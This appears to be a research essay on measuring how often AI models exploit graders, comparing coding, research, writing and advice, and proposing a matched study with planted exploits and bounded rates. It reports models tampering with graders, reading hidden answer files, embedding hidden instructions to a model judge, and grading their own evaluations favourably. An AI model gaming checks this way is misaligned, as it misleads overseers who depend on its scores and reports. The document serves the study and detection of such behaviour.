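*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a medical review, shows how much more a thorough search might find. Doctors found blood clots in 5.5% of patients when they looked only after a clinical sign, 15.1% when they scanned everyone on the seventh day, and 20.7% when they scanned twice a week. The patients came from different studies, so other differences may have contributed. According to the review, routine scanning finds more clots in the legs without reducing the number that reach the lungs. A more thorough search for coding exploits may similarly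 find many that do little harm.

Researchers are likely to search harder for exploits where they have already found some. After finding one hard-coded answer, a team can write a program to look for others. But if its members read 50 pieces of advice and find nothing, they may stop, even though they would have missed most exploits.

### A tenfold gap between two kinds of task

The largest direct comparison involving research is in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen models each attempted 38 tasks once, with instructions that neither requested nor forbade cheating. The models exploited the scoring in 30.5% of runs on 20 open-ended "research-pipeline" tasks and in 2.9% of runs on 18 narrowly specified tasks, such as making an encryption program faster. Every model did so on at least three tasks.

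A single language model labelled the runs after reading the full record of each session, the final submission, and the results of automatic checks for signs such as an altered grader or access to hidden answers. Huang and colleagues did not check these labels against human ones, so the model's sensitivity and specificity are unknown. Agreement between models would not have been enough to validate the labels, since the two judges that Prasad and colleagues used sometimes agreed on a wrong label.

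Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. For the true rates to be equal, the labelling model would have had to miss more than 90% of the exploits on the narrow tasks, if its research labels were all correct, or wrongly flag about 28% of the honest research runs, if its narrow-task labels were. Applied to all 646 runs, the two published rates give about 113 exploits, but Huang and colleagues count 105, so some runs are probably missing.

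The cause of the gap is harder to establish because the two groups of tasks differ in several ways. In one research task, an agent had to write a report that scored at least 0.90 with a model judge. The scoring program capped every score at 0.78 unless the report contained a hidden instruction to the judge, so only an exploit could pass. In another, the agent had to reproduce a paper's claim of 90% accuracy, although an honest attempt reaches about 62%. Many of the narrow tasks ask for faster code, which an agent can often deliver honestly. The research tasks may have produced more exploits because honest work was less likely to succeed.

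The kinds of loophole also differ. Several research tasks left the test answers in a file the agent could read. One required the agent to build its own evaluation of a model and accepted whatever score the agent reported. Every model that ran this task graded itself favourably enough to be counted as exploiting it, although building the evaluation was part of the assignment. Without that task, the research rate would fall only to about 27%. But the rate is based on just 20 tasks, and six that every model exploited would be enough to produce 30%, so a different choice of tasks could give a very different figure.

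The two groups don't separate research from coding, and neither represents writing or advice. The research group includes sorting 20 million numbers faster and speeding up a program that compares strings, while the narrow group includes training a model to recognise unsafe requests. Nearly all the tasks in both groups involve code. Only four tasks, two research proposals and two reports, asked for prose graded by a judge, and Huang and colleagues had deliberately made those judges easy to fool. No task asked for advice to a person who would act on it. The study shows that the same models can exploit one set of technical tasks far more often than another, but it gives no estimate for the patient with a stent or for policies trained against a model judge.

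### Reporting a range

Researchers who know a detector's sensitivity only roughly can report a range of exploit rates. Suppose they record exploits in 3% of advice outputs, there are no false alarms, and the sensitivity is somewhere between 20% and 60%. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity, so

lowest true rate = 3% / 0.60 = 5%

highest true rate = 3% / 0.20 = 15%

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used this method to estimate how many people had COVID-19, and extended it to people who had not taken a test. Suppose, similarly, that the advice reviewers never checked 10% of the outputs. If all of those were exploits, the true rate could be as high as 25%. If the reviewers checked the most suspicious outputs first, the share of exploits should be no higher among the unchecked outputs than among the checked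 ones, and the upper limit falls to about 17%.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, argue that readers learn more from a range based on believable assumptions than from an exact estimate based on assumptions nobody can justify. Their own range for the infection rate in Illinois in April 2020 was 0.1% to 51.7%.

Stoye found that one of their assumptions had made the upper limit unnecessarily high. They had assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong, so the upper limit could never fall below 40%, whatever the data showed. Stoye made an assumption about the test's sensitivity instead and got much lower upper limits. Researchers auditing advice could make the same mistake by guessing what share of the unflagged outputs are exploits, which is nearly the same as guessing the answer. They can measure sensitivity by planting known exploits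 among the outputs.

Ranges also show whether the evidence supports a ranking. If coding has a recorded rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity between 80% and 95%, its true rate is between 4.7% and 5.6%. The range for advice is 5% to 15%, so advice is probably worse, but the ranges overlap, so coding could be worse. The researchers could settle this without an exact figure for sensitivity by showing that reviewers catch less than about 53% of the exploits in advice, which would put the true rate for advice above 5.6%.

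This holds only if reviewers never flag honest advice. If they might wrongly flag up to 3% of it, every flag could be a mistake, and the range becomes 0% to 15%.

The calculation also leaves out sampling error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to include it. The study used a classifier to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier had caught 61 of 70 known pairs, a sensitivity of 87%, but with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 93%. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, redrawing the papers and the two error rates at random each time, and reported the middle 95% of the results. This accounts for small samples but still assumes that the error rates are the same for every pair. If reviewers might be much worse on one kind of advice, researchers should also widen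 the range of sensitivities.

### A matched comparison

A fairer study would keep conditions as similar as possible across the domains and measure any differences in detection that remain.

1. **Choose ordinary tasks.** They draw tasks at random from real requests for code, research, writing and advice, without planting loopholes. They then choose tasks of similar difficulty, so that the original model produces acceptable work about equally often in each domain.

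2. **Start from the same models.** Each domain gets its own copy of every model, because exploits learned in one domain can spread to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, training a model to game code alone raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%.

3. **Apply equal pressure.** The same judge grades all the domains. For each task, the model writes 64 outputs, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Equal numbers of training steps would be less comparable, because training reinforces an exploit only if the policy happens to produce it and the judge rewards it, as Lyu and colleagues found. Selection is not perfectly equal either. If the judge gives many tied scores in one domain, keeping the best of 64 has less effect there.

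4. **Grade the code in two ways.** The judge reads each program but cannot run it, just as it can only read a piece of advice. Its score alone decides which program the researchers keep. Hidden tests then show whether the program works, without influencing the choice, much like the hidden answer key in the experiments by Zhou.

5. **Audit each domain with equal effort.** Qualified auditors examine the same number of outputs in each domain, with the same time and the same kind of instructions. They don't know the judge's score or how many candidates an output had to beat. The auditors of code also work without running it at first.

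6. **Measure the auditors' mistakes.** The researchers mix known exploits and carefully checked honest outputs into every batch. This gives a separate sensitivity and specificity for each domain.

The researchers also need one definition that works for coding, research, writing and advice. They could count each output that gets a passing grade it doesn't deserve from the judge. To leave out the judge's ordinary errors, they would then measure how much the share of such outputs rises as the number of candidates goes from one to 64. They would not have to decide whether a program that fails a hidden test was an exploit or a genuine mistake, which Gabor and colleagues had to do case by case.

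Preventing the judge from running code makes a large difference to its accuracy. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a model judge decide whether newly written tests would block known exploits, then checked its answers by running the tests. Running them gave a clear answer in 61 of the cases where the judge had said yes, and the judge was wrong in 30 of those.

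### What the results would mean

Suppose hidden tests show that 10% of the selected programs passed undeservedly. Auditors who only read the code find undeserved passes in 3% of the programs, with no false alarms, so their sensitivity is 30%. Auditors of advice find them in 4% of cases. If their sensitivity were also 30%, the true rate for advice would be about 13%, which is worse than for coding. But bad advice may be easier or harder to recognise than faulty code. If the planted exploits show only that the sensitivity for advice is between 20% and 60%, the true rate is between 7% and 20%, so advice could be better or worse than coding.

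| Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests find many more undeserved passes in code than auditors do by reading | Reading misses many bad programs, so the count for advice may also be much too low |
| The tests and the auditors find the same bad programs | Auditors can recognise bad code by reading, so access to tests explains little of the difference between domains |
| Auditors reject many programs that work | Their standards may be too strict, and the count for advice may be too high if its auditors make similar mistakes |
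| Corrected rates are nearly equal, with narrow ranges | The judge is about equally exploitable in both domains under this much selection |
| The corrected range for one domain is entirely above the other | The judge awards more undeserved passes in that domain |
| One domain has more undeserved passes, but they rise equally with selection | The judge makes more ordinary errors there, and selection adds no more exploits than elsewhere |
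| The ranges overlap widely | The study cannot rank the domains |

Poor detection also increases the number of outputs the auditors have to read. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing true exploit rates of 5% and 15%, they would need about 140 outputs per domain if they caught every exploit, and about 500 if they caught 30% in both domains. Planted cases would add to these numbers.

The design compares domains by how easily a judge that can only read the work awards undeserved grades. Developers usually train coding systems on tests, so the result would not show how often those systems cheat. To measure that, the researchers could select another set of programs by their results on visible tests and check them with the hidden ones. Comparing the cheating rate found this way with the rate for advice would combine the effects of domain and grader, but it would be closer to what users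 of the two kinds of system encounter.

Writing is the hardest domain to include because qualified readers may disagree about which planted features of style are exploits, and sensitivity has no definite value where they disagree. Researchers could limit the comparison to faults that readers agree on, such as false quotations.
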